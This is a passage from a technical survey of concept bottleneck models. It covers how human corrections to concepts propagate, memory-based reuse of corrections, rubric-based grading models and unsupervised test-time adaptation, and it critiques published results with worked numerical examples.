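| Without dependence | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 68.2% | 91.8% |

With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the residual stochastic model exceeded 90% accuracy. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual was still adding useful information.

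The loss for fully corrected concepts seems to matter more than updating the residual. Marcou and colleagues trained a version without this loss and with 500 residual values instead of the usual 20. Correcting concepts in that version left its accuracy almost unchanged, even though the program updated the residual each time. With the loss, the model responded well to corrections with either 20 or 500 values. They did not test the same model with the residual held fixed, so their results don't show that updating the residual makes corrections work.

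The update may also have little effect. Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and a residual value can rise and fall together across images because their means do, while their covariance for any one image stays close to zero. In that case, correcting the concept barely changes the residual. On AwA2, the first few corrections made the displayed concepts slightly less accurate on average, before further corrections improved them.

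When the update does work, it creates a problem for the reader, because most of the change in the prediction can come from the residual rather than the corrected concept. In the invented lesion model with the score $0.3a + 0.2b + 3z - 2$, the radiologist's correction of "irregular margin" ($a$) from 0.2 to 1 raised the probability of malignancy only from 0.24 to 0.28, because the residual $z$ stayed at 0.2. If the program also raises $z$ to 0.6, the probability becomes 0.57, but the margin accounts for only 0.24 of the total 1.44-point rise in the score.

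The radiologist sees one concept change and the probability more than double, and would naturally conclude that the margin strongly affects the model's prediction. The larger change may be justified, because an irregular margin can be evidence of other signs missing from the concept list. But the radiologist can't tell from the screen whether this lesion has those signs. The program could at least run the label predictor again with the old residual and show how much of the change came from the named concepts.

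Marcou and colleagues hope the covariances will help people work out what each residual value encodes. The patterns in their two published examples differ between images, so a residual value may not have one stable meaning.

### When the learned dependence is wrong

An exact update is only as accurate as the probabilities it starts from. Suppose a model assigns a photograph a 95% probability of belonging to a latent class of mostly black terns and a 5% probability of belonging to a class of pale seabirds. A birdwatcher correctly enters "white underparts", which 90% of the pale seabirds have. The table shows how the result depends on the probability the model assigns to white underparts in the black tern class.

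| Learned probability of white underparts in the tern class | Probability of the tern class after the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 |

Bayes' rule gives the right result for both sets of inputs. But if one tern in ten really has white underparts and the model has learned that only one in a hundred does, a true correction makes it switch from the right class to a wrong one. Its predictions for every other concept then shift towards the description of a pale seabird. Species-level labels make this error more likely, as they do in the realignment network.

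The model also has to weigh the learned dependence against the image, and the right balance changes when the images change. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) sets this balance with a parameter $\alpha$. The model multiplies the encoder's probabilities, raised to the power $1-\alpha$, by those from the learned dependence, raised to the power $\alpha$. For the unchecked concepts, it uses only the encoder at $\alpha = 0$ and only the learned dependence at $\alpha = 1$.

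They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Turning the images upside down cut accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, their model was 23 points more accurate than the next best model in the comparison, which included the stochastic model. One likely reason is that the stochastic model adds its update to the encoder's mean logits, so badly wrong means still strongly affect the result.

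The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 on ordinary images, but on the upside-down images accuracy kept rising with $\alpha$ until the model ignored the encoder's values for the unchecked digit. Chen and Zhao set $\alpha$ to 0.9 for all their tests on altered images, but a clinic would not know in advance that its images had changed this way. The test also altered only the images, not the relationships between the digits. In a hospital where two findings occur together less often than in the training data, a high $\alpha$ would make the errors worse.

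Chen and Zhao describe their update as causal, meaning that a correction changes a concept's effects but not its causes. This is questionable when the correction is an observation of what is in an image, since seeing an effect is evidence for its cause. In their tests, they corrected causes before effects, and in that order the causal calculation gives the same result as ordinary conditioning. The gains are therefore weak evidence that causal reasoning helps.

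Even when the dependence is wrong, an explicit distribution is easier to examine and repair than a network that revises the concepts directly. Before anyone uses the model, a developer can calculate how confirming each concept would change the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that users could also edit the covariances. A radiologist who didn't want "lung lesion" to raise the value for a support device could ask for the covariance between them to be set to zero.

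Developers can also check the updated values against annotations. If the model moves many unchecked concepts to about 0.67, roughly two thirds of them should be present. Vandenhirtz et al. and Park published such calibration results only for uncorrected predictions, where both of their models did better than a model without dependence between concepts. Park tested a latent-class model on CIFAR-10 after 20 corrections, and the remaining concepts had an ROC-AUC of 0.961, against 0.945 without dependence. This shows that the model ranked the unchecked concepts well, but it doesn't show that a value of 0.67 is an accurate probability, especially for a bird that differs from the rest of its species.

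## Correcting without a person, from past mistakes

In the stochastic and latent-class models, every update starts with a person checking the image. Someone who has fixed the same kind of error twenty times may reasonably want the model to correct the next one alone. A memory model does this by copying old corrections onto new images. A grading model called REC-CBM instead learns how unreliable its concept scores tend to be and accounts for that when it calculates the grade.

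### A store of old corrections

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add two stores to an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The first holds the encodings of images that the model got wrong. An encoding is the list of numbers that the encoder computes just before it outputs the concept activations. The second store holds the concept values that a person entered for each of those images. A new image goes through four steps:

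1. The encoder computes the new image's encoding.
2. The program finds the stored mistake with the nearest encoding, measured by ordinary straight-line distance.
3. If the distance is at most a threshold $t_d$, the program overwrites the new image's concept activations with the stored correction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
4. The label predictor computes the answer.

If the threshold is too low, the program hardly ever reuses a correction. If it is too high, the program copies corrections between images that have little in common. Steinmann and colleagues call a stored correction $i$ valid for an image $x$ with label $y$ if it does not turn a right answer into a wrong one:

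$$f(g(x)) = y \;\Rightarrow\; f\big(g(x)|_i\big) = y,$$

where $g(x)|_i$ is the list of concept activations after the program has applied the correction. In practice, they look for the largest threshold at which class accuracy over a whole dataset is no lower with the copied corrections than without them. A copied correction can therefore still spoil some right answers, provided that others fix at least as many wrong ones.

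They tested the model on CUB photographs altered with noise, blur, blacked-out patches or colour changes, and on two sets of handwritten digits. For the digits, the concepts record which digit the image shows, and the label is whether it is even or odd. One digit set had 95% of its training examples of the digit 9 removed. In the other, the digits' colours were a misleading clue during training. An oracle supplied the stored corrections. The table gives class accuracy, with a model fine-tuned on the correction data for comparison.

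| Test | No memory | Memory | Fine-tuned | Corrected images, before | Corrected images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CUB | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% | 5.0% | 88.7% |
| Digits with few 9s | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 22.5% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 20.1% | 85.9% |

The last two columns cover only the images that the program selected for correction. On CUB it selected about 289 of roughly 5,800 test photographs, or 5%, and the model had misclassified nearly all of those 289. But the program left 87% of the model's errors on CUB untouched, along with 73% on the coloured digits and 64% on the digits with few 9s. Steinmann and colleagues designed it to be cautious, and it rarely overwrote the concepts for images that the model had classified correctly (fewer than 1% of them on CUB).

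The CUB test was also easier than it sounds. The memory held corrections for the unaltered versions of the same test photographs, so the program mostly had to match a blurred or noisy photograph to its original rather than apply a correction from one bird to another. And because CUB gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, copying a full correction nearly gives the program the species it is supposed to identify.

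One of the CUB figures looks wrong. Steinmann and colleagues report that the memory raised concept accuracy from 94.7% to 98.7% over the whole test, and from 86.4% to 99.0% on the corrected photographs, which made up 5% of the total. The improvement on those photographs should raise overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points, not the reported 4.

The memory helps when a model keeps making the same kind of mistake. On the standard digit set, where the model was right 97.7% of the time and its few errors had little in common, the program made no corrections.

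### Right answers from false concepts

The validity rule checks only the class label. It does not require the copied concepts to be true of the new image.

Suppose the model once read a badly written 7 as a 4, and a person corrected it. Later the model receives a 9 with a similar encoding and reads that as a 4 too, so it answers "even". The program finds the stored mistake and overwrites the concepts with "7". The label predictor now correctly answers "odd", but the explanation is still wrong because the image shows a 9, and the correct answer gives a reader less reason to doubt it.

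The rule restricts only corrections to images that the model had classified correctly, so this copy counts as valid, as would any other correction to the same image. Even for correctly classified images, the rule gives little protection. If the model had read the 9 correctly and the program had overwritten it with "7", the answer would have stayed "odd" and accuracy would not have changed, but the explanation would have become false.

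The published results allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Each digit is coded as ten values, a single 1 and nine 0s. A copied correction with the wrong digit gets two of the ten values wrong, so its concept accuracy is 80%, compared with 100% for one with the correct digit. If a share $p$ of the copied digits is correct, the average concept accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2p$. The table applies this formula to the corrected images, assuming that each correction replaced all ten values and that a correct digit always led to the right answer. It includes a third test, in which Steinmann and colleagues trained the model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers.

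| Test | Copied digit right | Answer right | Answer right but digit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with few 9s | 94% | 94% | under 1% |
| Coloured digits | 78% | 86% | 8% |
| House numbers | 37% | 61% | 24% |

On the house numbers, nearly two thirds of the copied digits were false, and about 40% of the right answers relied on a false digit. The copied values were still more accurate than the model's own, raising concept accuracy on these images from 63.1% to 87.3%. But accuracy at telling even numbers from odd ones is a poor measure of how often the explanation was true.

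Developers could easily add a stricter rule. They already have concept annotations for the images they use to set the threshold, so they could also require the copied concepts to match those annotations in, say, 95% of cases. This would probably have prevented most of the copying on the house numbers.

The problem may get worse as the memory fills up. When Steinmann and colleagues gave the program more stored corrections, its accuracy on the images it corrected fell. They explain that more new images then lie close to a stored mistake by chance. This could affect a hospital that saved every correction for years.

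The program should give copied values their own mark on the screen, as it should for inferred ones. It could also show the stored image beside the new one, so that a user who saw a 7 next to a 9 would immediately spot the error. Steinmann and colleagues point out that users can inspect the memory and delete bad entries. Users need this ability because a wrong entry, whether made carelessly or maliciously, can affect every similar image that follows.

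### Teaching the encoder instead

Fine-tuning did much better than the memory on the coloured digits and somewhat better on CUB, but after a single pass through the data it did not beat the memory on any of the three tests. Steinmann and colleagues defend the memory on practical grounds, because adding a correction requires no training and removing one is just as easy, whereas a correction can't simply be deleted from a fine-tuned network's weights.

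However, fine-tuning is better for the explanation, because a fine-tuned encoder still computes each concept value from the current image. If it reads a 9 as a 7, the error at least reflects something about that image, whereas a copied "7" describes an earlier one.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to get the benefit of retraining at a lower cost. They note that correcting a concept for one image leaves the encoder's underlying flaw in place, so similar errors can return. Their method estimates how the network's weights would have come out if the training data had contained the corrected label. For an encoder with weights $\theta$, the estimate is

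$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1} \sum \big( \nabla L(\tilde{c}) - \nabla L(c) \big),$$

where $c$ is the old concept label, $\tilde{c}$ is the corrected one, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the concept loss for a given label, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Subtracting the difference moves the weights towards the corrected label and away from the old one. The label predictor needs a similar update, because its inputs have changed. The formula is accurate for small changes, so it suits a handful of corrections better than a thorough revision of the data.

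### Asking a person about likely mistakes

The memory model can also use its store of mistakes to flag new images for a person's input. In this mode, it stores an image only if both the predicted answer and some of the predicted concepts were wrong, since correcting concepts can't fix an error in the label predictor. It flags a new image when enough stored mistakes lie within the threshold. The number required ranges from one to five, depending on the setting.

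The obvious alternative is to flag images for which the model gives its top answer a low probability. On ordinary CUB photographs, the two methods found errors about equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 84.8% for the memory and 83.7% for the low-probability rule. The memory did much better on the coloured digits, where training had taught the model a misleading shortcut, scoring 83.4% against 65.7%. A model that relies on such a shortcut can be confident and wrong, and the low-probability rule misses those errors.

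The next table compares copying with flagging on the two digit sets. It shows how much of the gap between the model's original accuracy and 100% each approach closed. An oracle corrected the flagged images.

| Test | Copying old corrections | Flagging and asking |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with few 9s | 32% | 70% |
| Coloured digits | 20% | 90% |

Flagging achieved far more, and because the oracle entered the digit that each image showed, the corrected explanations were also true. But it could take a lot of the person's time. Picking coloured digits at random closed 60% of the gap, which would require asking about roughly 60% of the images. If the memory flagged a similar number, a person would have to check most of the dataset.

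Copying a correction should require a closer match than flagging an image for a person, because nobody checks the copied correction. On CUB it did, with a distance threshold of 3.5 for copying and 10 or 11 for flagging. But Steinmann and colleagues tuned the two modes separately, and on the coloured digits the threshold was 7 to 8.5 for copying and only 3 or 4 for flagging. The program therefore copied corrections between images that were too far apart for it to flag, which may be one reason why about a fifth of the copied digits were wrong.

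The memory flags whole images, leaving the person to work out which concepts are wrong, whereas Pugnana and colleagues' deferring model flags individual concepts. For one photograph of a sparrow, it flagged only 5 of the 112 concepts, including the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was barely visible. Without the answers for those concepts, the model would have chosen the wrong species. But across all of CUB, where the simulated people sometimes made mistakes, deferring on concepts did not clearly improve species accuracy.

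The program could also combine the two modes by suggesting the old correction, which the person could accept or reject with one click. This would be quicker than entering the values from scratch, but people might accept suggestions without checking them. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' studies left most wrong values unchanged, which gives some reason to expect this.

### Rubric scores as unreliable measurements

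*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with past errors in a more general way. It describes a model that grades students' written answers. The model's concepts are the dimensions of a marking rubric, such as "factual correctness" or "use of evidence", each scored on three or five levels. Markers often disagree about these scores, and the dimensions overlap, so the researchers treat each predicted score as an imperfect measurement of a quality that nobody can observe directly.

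The name stands for "rubric-aware error-correction concept bottleneck model", but the model leaves its predicted rubric scores unchanged. The researchers first train the encoder to predict the scores, then freeze it and train a layer between the scores and the grade predictor. This layer calculates a separate, adjusted list, and the grade predictor uses only that list. The teacher can still see the original scores.

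The adjustment comes from a standard model of measurement error. If $s$ is the list of predicted scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z$ is the list of true qualities, then

$$s = z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Omega^{-1}), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, D).$$

The matrix $D$ holds the amount of noise in each score, and $\Omega$ describes how the true qualities are related. Training sets both. The best estimate of $z$ is then

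$$\mu = A s, \qquad A = (\Omega + D^{-1})^{-1} D^{-1}.$$

For a single dimension unrelated to the others, $A$ is just the share of the variation in the scores that is real:

$$A = \frac{\text{variance of the true quality}}{\text{variance of the true quality} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the layer halves the score. When dimensions are related, the layer can also use a reliable score to adjust a noisier one.

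The matrix $A$ is the same for every student, so the layer cannot detect when the encoder has scored a particular essay wrongly. The grade predictor is also linear, with weights $W$, so the scores for the possible grades are $W\mu = (WA)s$. An ordinary linear grade predictor could have the same combined weights $WA$, so the measurement-error model is a way of training those weights. This helps the explanation, because a reader who has $WA$ can reproduce the grade from the displayed rubric scores.

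Zhao and colleagues examine an answer to "What is a linked list?", which the model correctly gave grade 4. The layer multiplied every score by about 0.51, reducing fluency from 0.954 to 0.485 and elaboration from 0.403 to 0.202. Doubling the grade predictor's weights would almost exactly cancel this reduction, so for this answer the layer did little that ordinary weights could not have done.

The adjusted values should not be shown to students as improved rubric scores. The formula assumes that the true qualities average zero, so it pulls scores towards the bottom of the scale instead of towards a typical student's score. A fluent answer would look mediocre if 0.485 were read as its mark.

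### True, random and deliberately wrong scores

Zhao and colleagues tested how grades changed when a program replaced the predicted rubric scores. The three datasets contain short answers to computer science questions (Mohler), essays (ASAP 2.0) and answers to reading-comprehension questions (MOCHA). For each dataset, the program entered true scores from the annotations, random scores or deliberately wrong scores. The table shows the share of answers that received the right grade. The program replaced up to four of the eight scores for Mohler, and up to all of them for the other two datasets.

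| Dataset | No change | True scores | Random scores | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler | 70% | 75% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| ASAP 2.0 | 64% | about 70% | about 30% | about 30% |
| MOCHA | 72% | about 75% | about 28% | about 28% |

The large drops show that the grade depends on the rubric scores. True scores had a much smaller effect, adding 3 to 6 points. Even with every rubric score set to its true value, about 30% of the essays received the wrong grade.

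Zhao and colleagues attribute the limited gain partly to the measurement-error layer, which weakens every entry before it reaches the grade predictor. They describe this as an intended tradeoff that makes the model more robust to noisy predicted scores but reduces the benefit of human correction.

The results give only weak support for this account. The grade predictor learned its weights after the layer had shrunk the scores, so larger weights could make up for much of the shrinkage. Wrong entries cut accuracy by 34 to 44 points, which would be surprising if the layer were blocking much of their effect.

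The small gain has other plausible explanations. The program first replaced the scores that the model was most confident about, which were the least likely to need correcting. The grade predictor had also learned from fractional predictions such as 2.9, whereas the oracle entered whole levels. And a holistic grade may depend on things that the rubric leaves out. Running the same test on a version without the layer would show how much the layer reduces performance. Training a separate grade predictor on the true rubric scores would show how well those scores can predict the grade.

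The evidence for robustness is also mixed. Removing the layer lowered grading accuracy slightly. But when Zhao and colleagues kept the layer and removed the other two improvements, which make the rubric predictions better, accuracy on MOCHA fell by nearly half. The layer can compensate for moderate noise in the rubric scores, but evidently not for poor scores.

### A teacher overrides a score

Suppose a teacher reads the linked-list answer and raises its elaboration score from 0.403 to full marks, 1. The grade predictor receives about 0.51, because the measurement-error layer treats the teacher's score as one more noisy prediction. *EssayCBM* (2025), an earlier grader from the same university, also lets instructors adjust the concept scores, but a small network calculates the grade directly from those scores.

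The measurement-error model can already treat a teacher's score as less noisy than a predicted one. The program could set the noise for the overridden dimension close to zero and recalculate $A$, so that the teacher's score reaches the grade predictor almost unchanged. But the grade predictor learned from values about half that size, so it would probably overreact. Training would have to include some overridden scores for this to work.

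An override can also change how the model uses scores that the teacher left alone. In the model used for this example, the learned link between elaboration and fluency was strongly negative (partial correlation −0.63). Raising elaboration could therefore lower the fluency value that reaches the grade predictor without changing the fluency score on the screen. By contrast, Singhi and colleagues' realignment network displays its revised values.

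Wrong overrides could harm the grades more than correct ones improve them. As a crude estimate from the figures above, if a teacher's new scores for each answer were either all true or all wrong, the teacher would have to be right 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset, to improve the grades. Real teachers would change fewer scores and make smaller mistakes, so the true requirement is probably lower.

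Before saving an override, the program could show the teacher how the override would change the grade and how much weight each dimension carries. In the linked-list example, relevance added 0.75 to the model's score for grade 4, while terminology subtracted 0.01. Marking the terminology down would barely change that score. A teacher who thinks terminology should count for more would have to change the weights or enter the grade themselves, rather than override the rubric score.

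## Rewriting concept scores to fit unlabelled data

A hospital's scanner or staining method may make images look different from the ones its concept model learned from. The hospital has plenty of new images, but no concept annotations or diagnoses for them. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only the unlabelled images that arrive. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes CONDA, a test-time adaptation method that rewrites a concept model's concepts and label predictor without human input.

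### Guess, align, refit, add

CONDA builds on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The foundation model stays fixed. Each concept is a direction among those features, stored as a row of the matrix $C$. The concept scores $v$ and the class scores $s$ are

$$v = C\phi(x), \qquad s = Wv + b = WC\phi(x) + b,$$

where $W$ holds the label predictor's weights and $b$ its constants. For each batch of images, the program does four things:

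1. It guesses a label $\hat{y}$ for every image. One guess comes from a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Another comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the original data. The program keeps the more confident guess.
2. It adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores resemble those that the guessed class had in training.
3. It refits the label predictor to the guessed labels.
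4. It adds a few residual concept vectors and fits them to the guessed labels too.

The adapted model then classifies the same batch, and the program carries the changes over to the next one.

For the alignment in the second step, the developer must have saved the average concept scores $\mu_y$ and their covariance $\Sigma_y$ for each class $y$. The distance between an image's scores and a class is

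$$D_y(x) = \big(C\phi(x)-\mu_y\big)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}\big(C\phi(x)-\mu_y\big).$$

With $n$ images and $K$ classes, the program changes $C$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \log \frac{D_{\hat{y}}(x)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\neq\hat{y}} D_y(x)} + \lambda_{\text{frob}}\,\lVert C - C_s\rVert_F^2.$$

The fraction is small when the scores lie close to the guessed class and far from the others. The last term adds up the squared changes from the original concept matrix, $C_s$.

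To refit the label predictor, the program minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \log p(\hat{y}\mid x) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{sparse}}}{mK}\sum_y \Big(0.99\,\lVert w_y\rVert_1 + 0.01\,\lVert w_y\rVert_2^2\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts and $w_y$ is the list of weights for class $y$. The second term favours explanations that use few concepts.

The residual vectors $\tilde{C}$ and their weights $\tilde{W}$ add $\tilde{W}\tilde{C}\phi(x)$ and a constant to the class scores. Their objective is

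$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \log p(\hat{y}\mid x) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}L_{\text{sim}} - \lambda_{\text{coh}}L_{\text{coh}}.$$

$L_{\text{sim}}$ is high when the new vectors resemble the old ones or each other. $L_{\text{coh}}$ is the average score of the images that best fit each new vector. Rewarding a high $L_{\text{coh}}$ makes each new vector more likely to match a recognisable group of images.

All three objectives contain the guessed label $\hat{y}$. The program guesses the label, changes the concepts to fit it, and then displays those concepts as reasons for the label.

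### How a wrong guess becomes a reason

Suppose a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds using two concepts, "webbed feet" ($f$) and "grass" ($g$). Its waterbird score is $4f - g - 1.2$. In training, waterbirds had an average "webbed feet" score of 0.8 and landbirds 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A photograph shows a duck standing in a field. Its scores are $f = 0.7$ and $g = 0.6$, and its feet are indeed webbed. The original model correctly classifies it as a waterbird, with probability 0.73. But the zero-shot classifier has learned to associate grass with landbirds, so it labels the photograph "landbird" with high confidence.

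Considering the feet alone, the alignment term compares the squared distance to the guessed class, $(0.7-0.2)^2/0.04 = 6.25$, with the squared distance to the other class, 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.22. The program can lower it by reducing the score for webbed feet, for example by changing the concept's vector so that it subtracts half of the grass score:

| "Webbed feet" score | Distance to landbird | Distance to waterbird | Alignment term | Probability of waterbird |
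|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 3.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −1.39 | 0.45 |

The model now predicts "landbird", and its explanation includes the lack of webbed feet. The wrong guess has changed a correct concept score into an incorrect one that supports the guess. The change also affects later photographs, because the "webbed feet" score now measures something like "webbed feet and not much grass".

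A single wrong guess would probably have little effect. If the two concept vectors are at right angles and each has length 1, this change adds 0.25 to the sum of squares. Choi and colleagues used a weight of 2.5 for bird photographs, which makes the penalty about 0.63. In a batch of 32, one such photograph would lower the average alignment term by only 0.14, but five would outweigh the penalty if no others had the opposite effect.

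So wrong guesses do more harm when they are wrong in the same way. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random errors in concept labels tend to cancel out in training, while errors that follow the network's features do not. A classifier that mistakes every duck on grass for a landbird makes the second kind of error. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the trained model still got 98% of concept values right. With labels from CLIP, it got 56% right.

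### Equal decisions from different concepts

Good accuracy after adaptation would not show that the concepts had kept their meaning. Take any invertible matrix $A$ with one row and column per concept, and replace $C$ with $AC$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The class scores become

$$WA^{-1}AC\phi(x) + b = WC\phi(x) + b.$$

The class scores, probabilities and decisions stay the same for every possible image, but the displayed concept scores change from $v$ to $Av$. For example, if $A$ swaps the scores for "grass" and "webbed feet", a high score for "grass" becomes a high score for "webbed feet".

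The duck shows a less obvious case. Subtracting half the grass score from "webbed feet" lowered the duck's waterbird score from 1.0 to −0.2. If the program then changes the weight on grass from −1 to 1, the score returns to 1.0:

| Concepts | "Webbed feet" × weight | "Grass" × weight | Waterbird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.6 × −1 = −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1.0 |

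The same holds for every other photograph, since $4(f - 0.5g) + g = 4f - g$. But grass counts against a waterbird in the original explanation and in favour of one in the rewritten explanation. Accuracy, worst-class accuracy and calibration depend only on the answers, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is true.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a real example using images of coloured shapes, where the true concepts are known. They learned concept vectors from images that looked different from the test images. The vectors were 98% accurate on images like those they were learned from, but 77% accurate on the test images. A label predictor fitted to the resulting scores still reached 100% accuracy because it had learned to compensate for the errors in them. Applying the correct rule for turning concepts into classes to the same scores gave only 21% accuracy.

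Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a more general problem, joint reasoning shortcuts, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A model learns the wrong concepts together with a wrong rule, and the combination still gives the right labels in training. In one example, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, but no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. With the matrix $A$, by contrast, no new image would reveal the change.

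### What holds the concepts in place

CONDA restricts the matrix $A$ mainly by penalising changes to the concept vectors. It always measures these changes from the original vectors rather than those of the previous batch, which discourages the vectors from drifting gradually. However, the penalty treats all directions alike, even though a small turn towards the background can change a concept's meaning more than a larger turn in a direction along which images hardly differ.

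The saved class averages also help if the guesses are right and the classes still look as they did in training. But the alignment term depends only on each image's distances to the classes. With two classes, that is two numbers per image, however many concepts the model displays, so many different sets of scores fit equally well.

Two other restrictions do little to stop the model from rewriting its concept scores. The original concept vectors have length 1, but keeping them at that length would prevent only rescaling. The rewritten "webbed feet" vector could shrink back to length 1, and a slightly larger weight would make up for the shrinkage. The penalty on the label predictor's weights favours short explanations, whether or not they are true. In the duck example, the penalty is the same for both versions, because weights of 1 and −1 have the same size. The penalty also doesn't pull the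 weights back towards their original values.

Adjusting the concept vectors while keeping the label predictor fixed would remove some of this freedom, since most changes to the concepts would then change the answers. But with a hundred concepts and two classes, many changes to the scores would still cancel out in the weighted sums.

Information about the concepts can resolve ambiguities that the labels leave. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, datasets selected by concept, such as a set of dark red objects, determine the concept values except for their order, scale and offset. A value for "webbed feet" therefore could not also include grass. The result requires $n + 2$ suitable datasets for $n$ basic concepts, but CONDA's batches are not sorted by concept.

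### Accuracy follows the guesses

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on five datasets. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C add noise, blur and other distortions to the CIFAR photographs. In Waterbirds, the training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the test images reverse the backgrounds. In Metashift, the training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, and the test images show both animals with shelves. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, with one hospital's images kept for testing.

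The table gives the average accuracy per class for a concept model whose vectors come from example images of each concept.

| Test set | Zero-shot guess | Linear-probe guess | Concept model before | After CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 53.9% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 60.7% |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
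| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

Choi and colleagues report a gain of "up to 28%", which comes from Waterbirds. The gain is large mainly because the original model relied on backgrounds that the test reversed, so it did worse than random guessing. The adapted model is still right only about 61% of the time on this two-class task.

On all five datasets, the adapted model scores within 2.5 points of the better guesser. This suggests that much of the gain comes from copying the guesses. Copying lowers accuracy when the original model is better than the guessers. Another concept model, whose vectors were optimised for accuracy, became less accurate on three of the five datasets, including a fall from 89.8% to 85.1% on CIFAR10-C. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the Metashift photographs, the first concept model scored 89.0% without adaptation and 67.6% after alignment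 and refitting, close to the zero-shot classifier's 70.5%.

The circularity is clear from a test in which Choi and colleagues gave CONDA the true labels instead of guesses. Accuracy on CIFAR100-C rose to 97.3%, although the original model scored only 66.0% on undistorted photographs. The program had fitted the model to the answers for the same images it then classified. Choi and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound, but the figures mostly measure how well the program can fit a batch. Testing the adapted model on new images from the same source would show how much it had learned about images of that kind.

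Different steps help with different kinds of change. On distorted photographs and tissue from a new hospital, alignment alone did better than all the steps together. When the backgrounds changed, alignment did little, and refitting the label predictor alone did about as well as the full method. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ordinary classifiers: aligning features works best against changes in local image statistics and helps less with more abstract changes.

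The residual vectors raised accuracy only slightly, from 94.0% to 94.6% on Metashift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on noisy CIFAR10 photographs. They mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reran CONDA on other versions of these tasks. CONDA raised accuracy from 53.1% to 70.2% on a two-class bird task. With 200 bird species, where the zero-shot classifier was right only 1.9% of the time, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 0.8%. On one set of skin images, it fell from 72.1% to 13.1%, even though the zero-shot classifier scored 69.8%. Poor guesses by the zero-shot classifier therefore can't explain every failure, and the settings of the rerun may have contributed.

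### Do the names still fit?

Choi and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the adapted concepts remain meaningful. One is a set of diagrams showing which concepts support which class. On Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to support "waterbird" after adaptation. They take this as a success because the waterbirds in the test stand on land.

The diagrams describe the label predictor's weights, so they don't show whether "forest" still responds to forests. As with the duck, a weight can change sign because the program has altered another concept. If the concepts keep their meaning, the model has replaced one background shortcut with its opposite, and it would fail again if the birds returned to their usual surroundings.

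The other evidence is that three of the five residual vectors added on Waterbirds were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak". To name a vector, the program considers the existing concept names and words that ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, links to "bird", "water" and "land". CLIP scores how well each word fits each test image. The program picks the word whose scores are most similar to the vector's own, and accepts it if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8.

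This test is weaker than it sounds because cosine similarity can be high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. Suppose CLIP's scores for "beak" average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the vector's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the two are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.97. Correlation is a better test because it ignores the averages, and here it would be zero.

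The judge isn't independent either, because for Waterbirds one version of CLIP supplies the features and the zero-shot guesses, and another version supplies the names. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared concept labels from such models with expert annotations and found that the two could differ considerably. It also found no strong link between how well a concept model predicted labels and the quality of its concepts.

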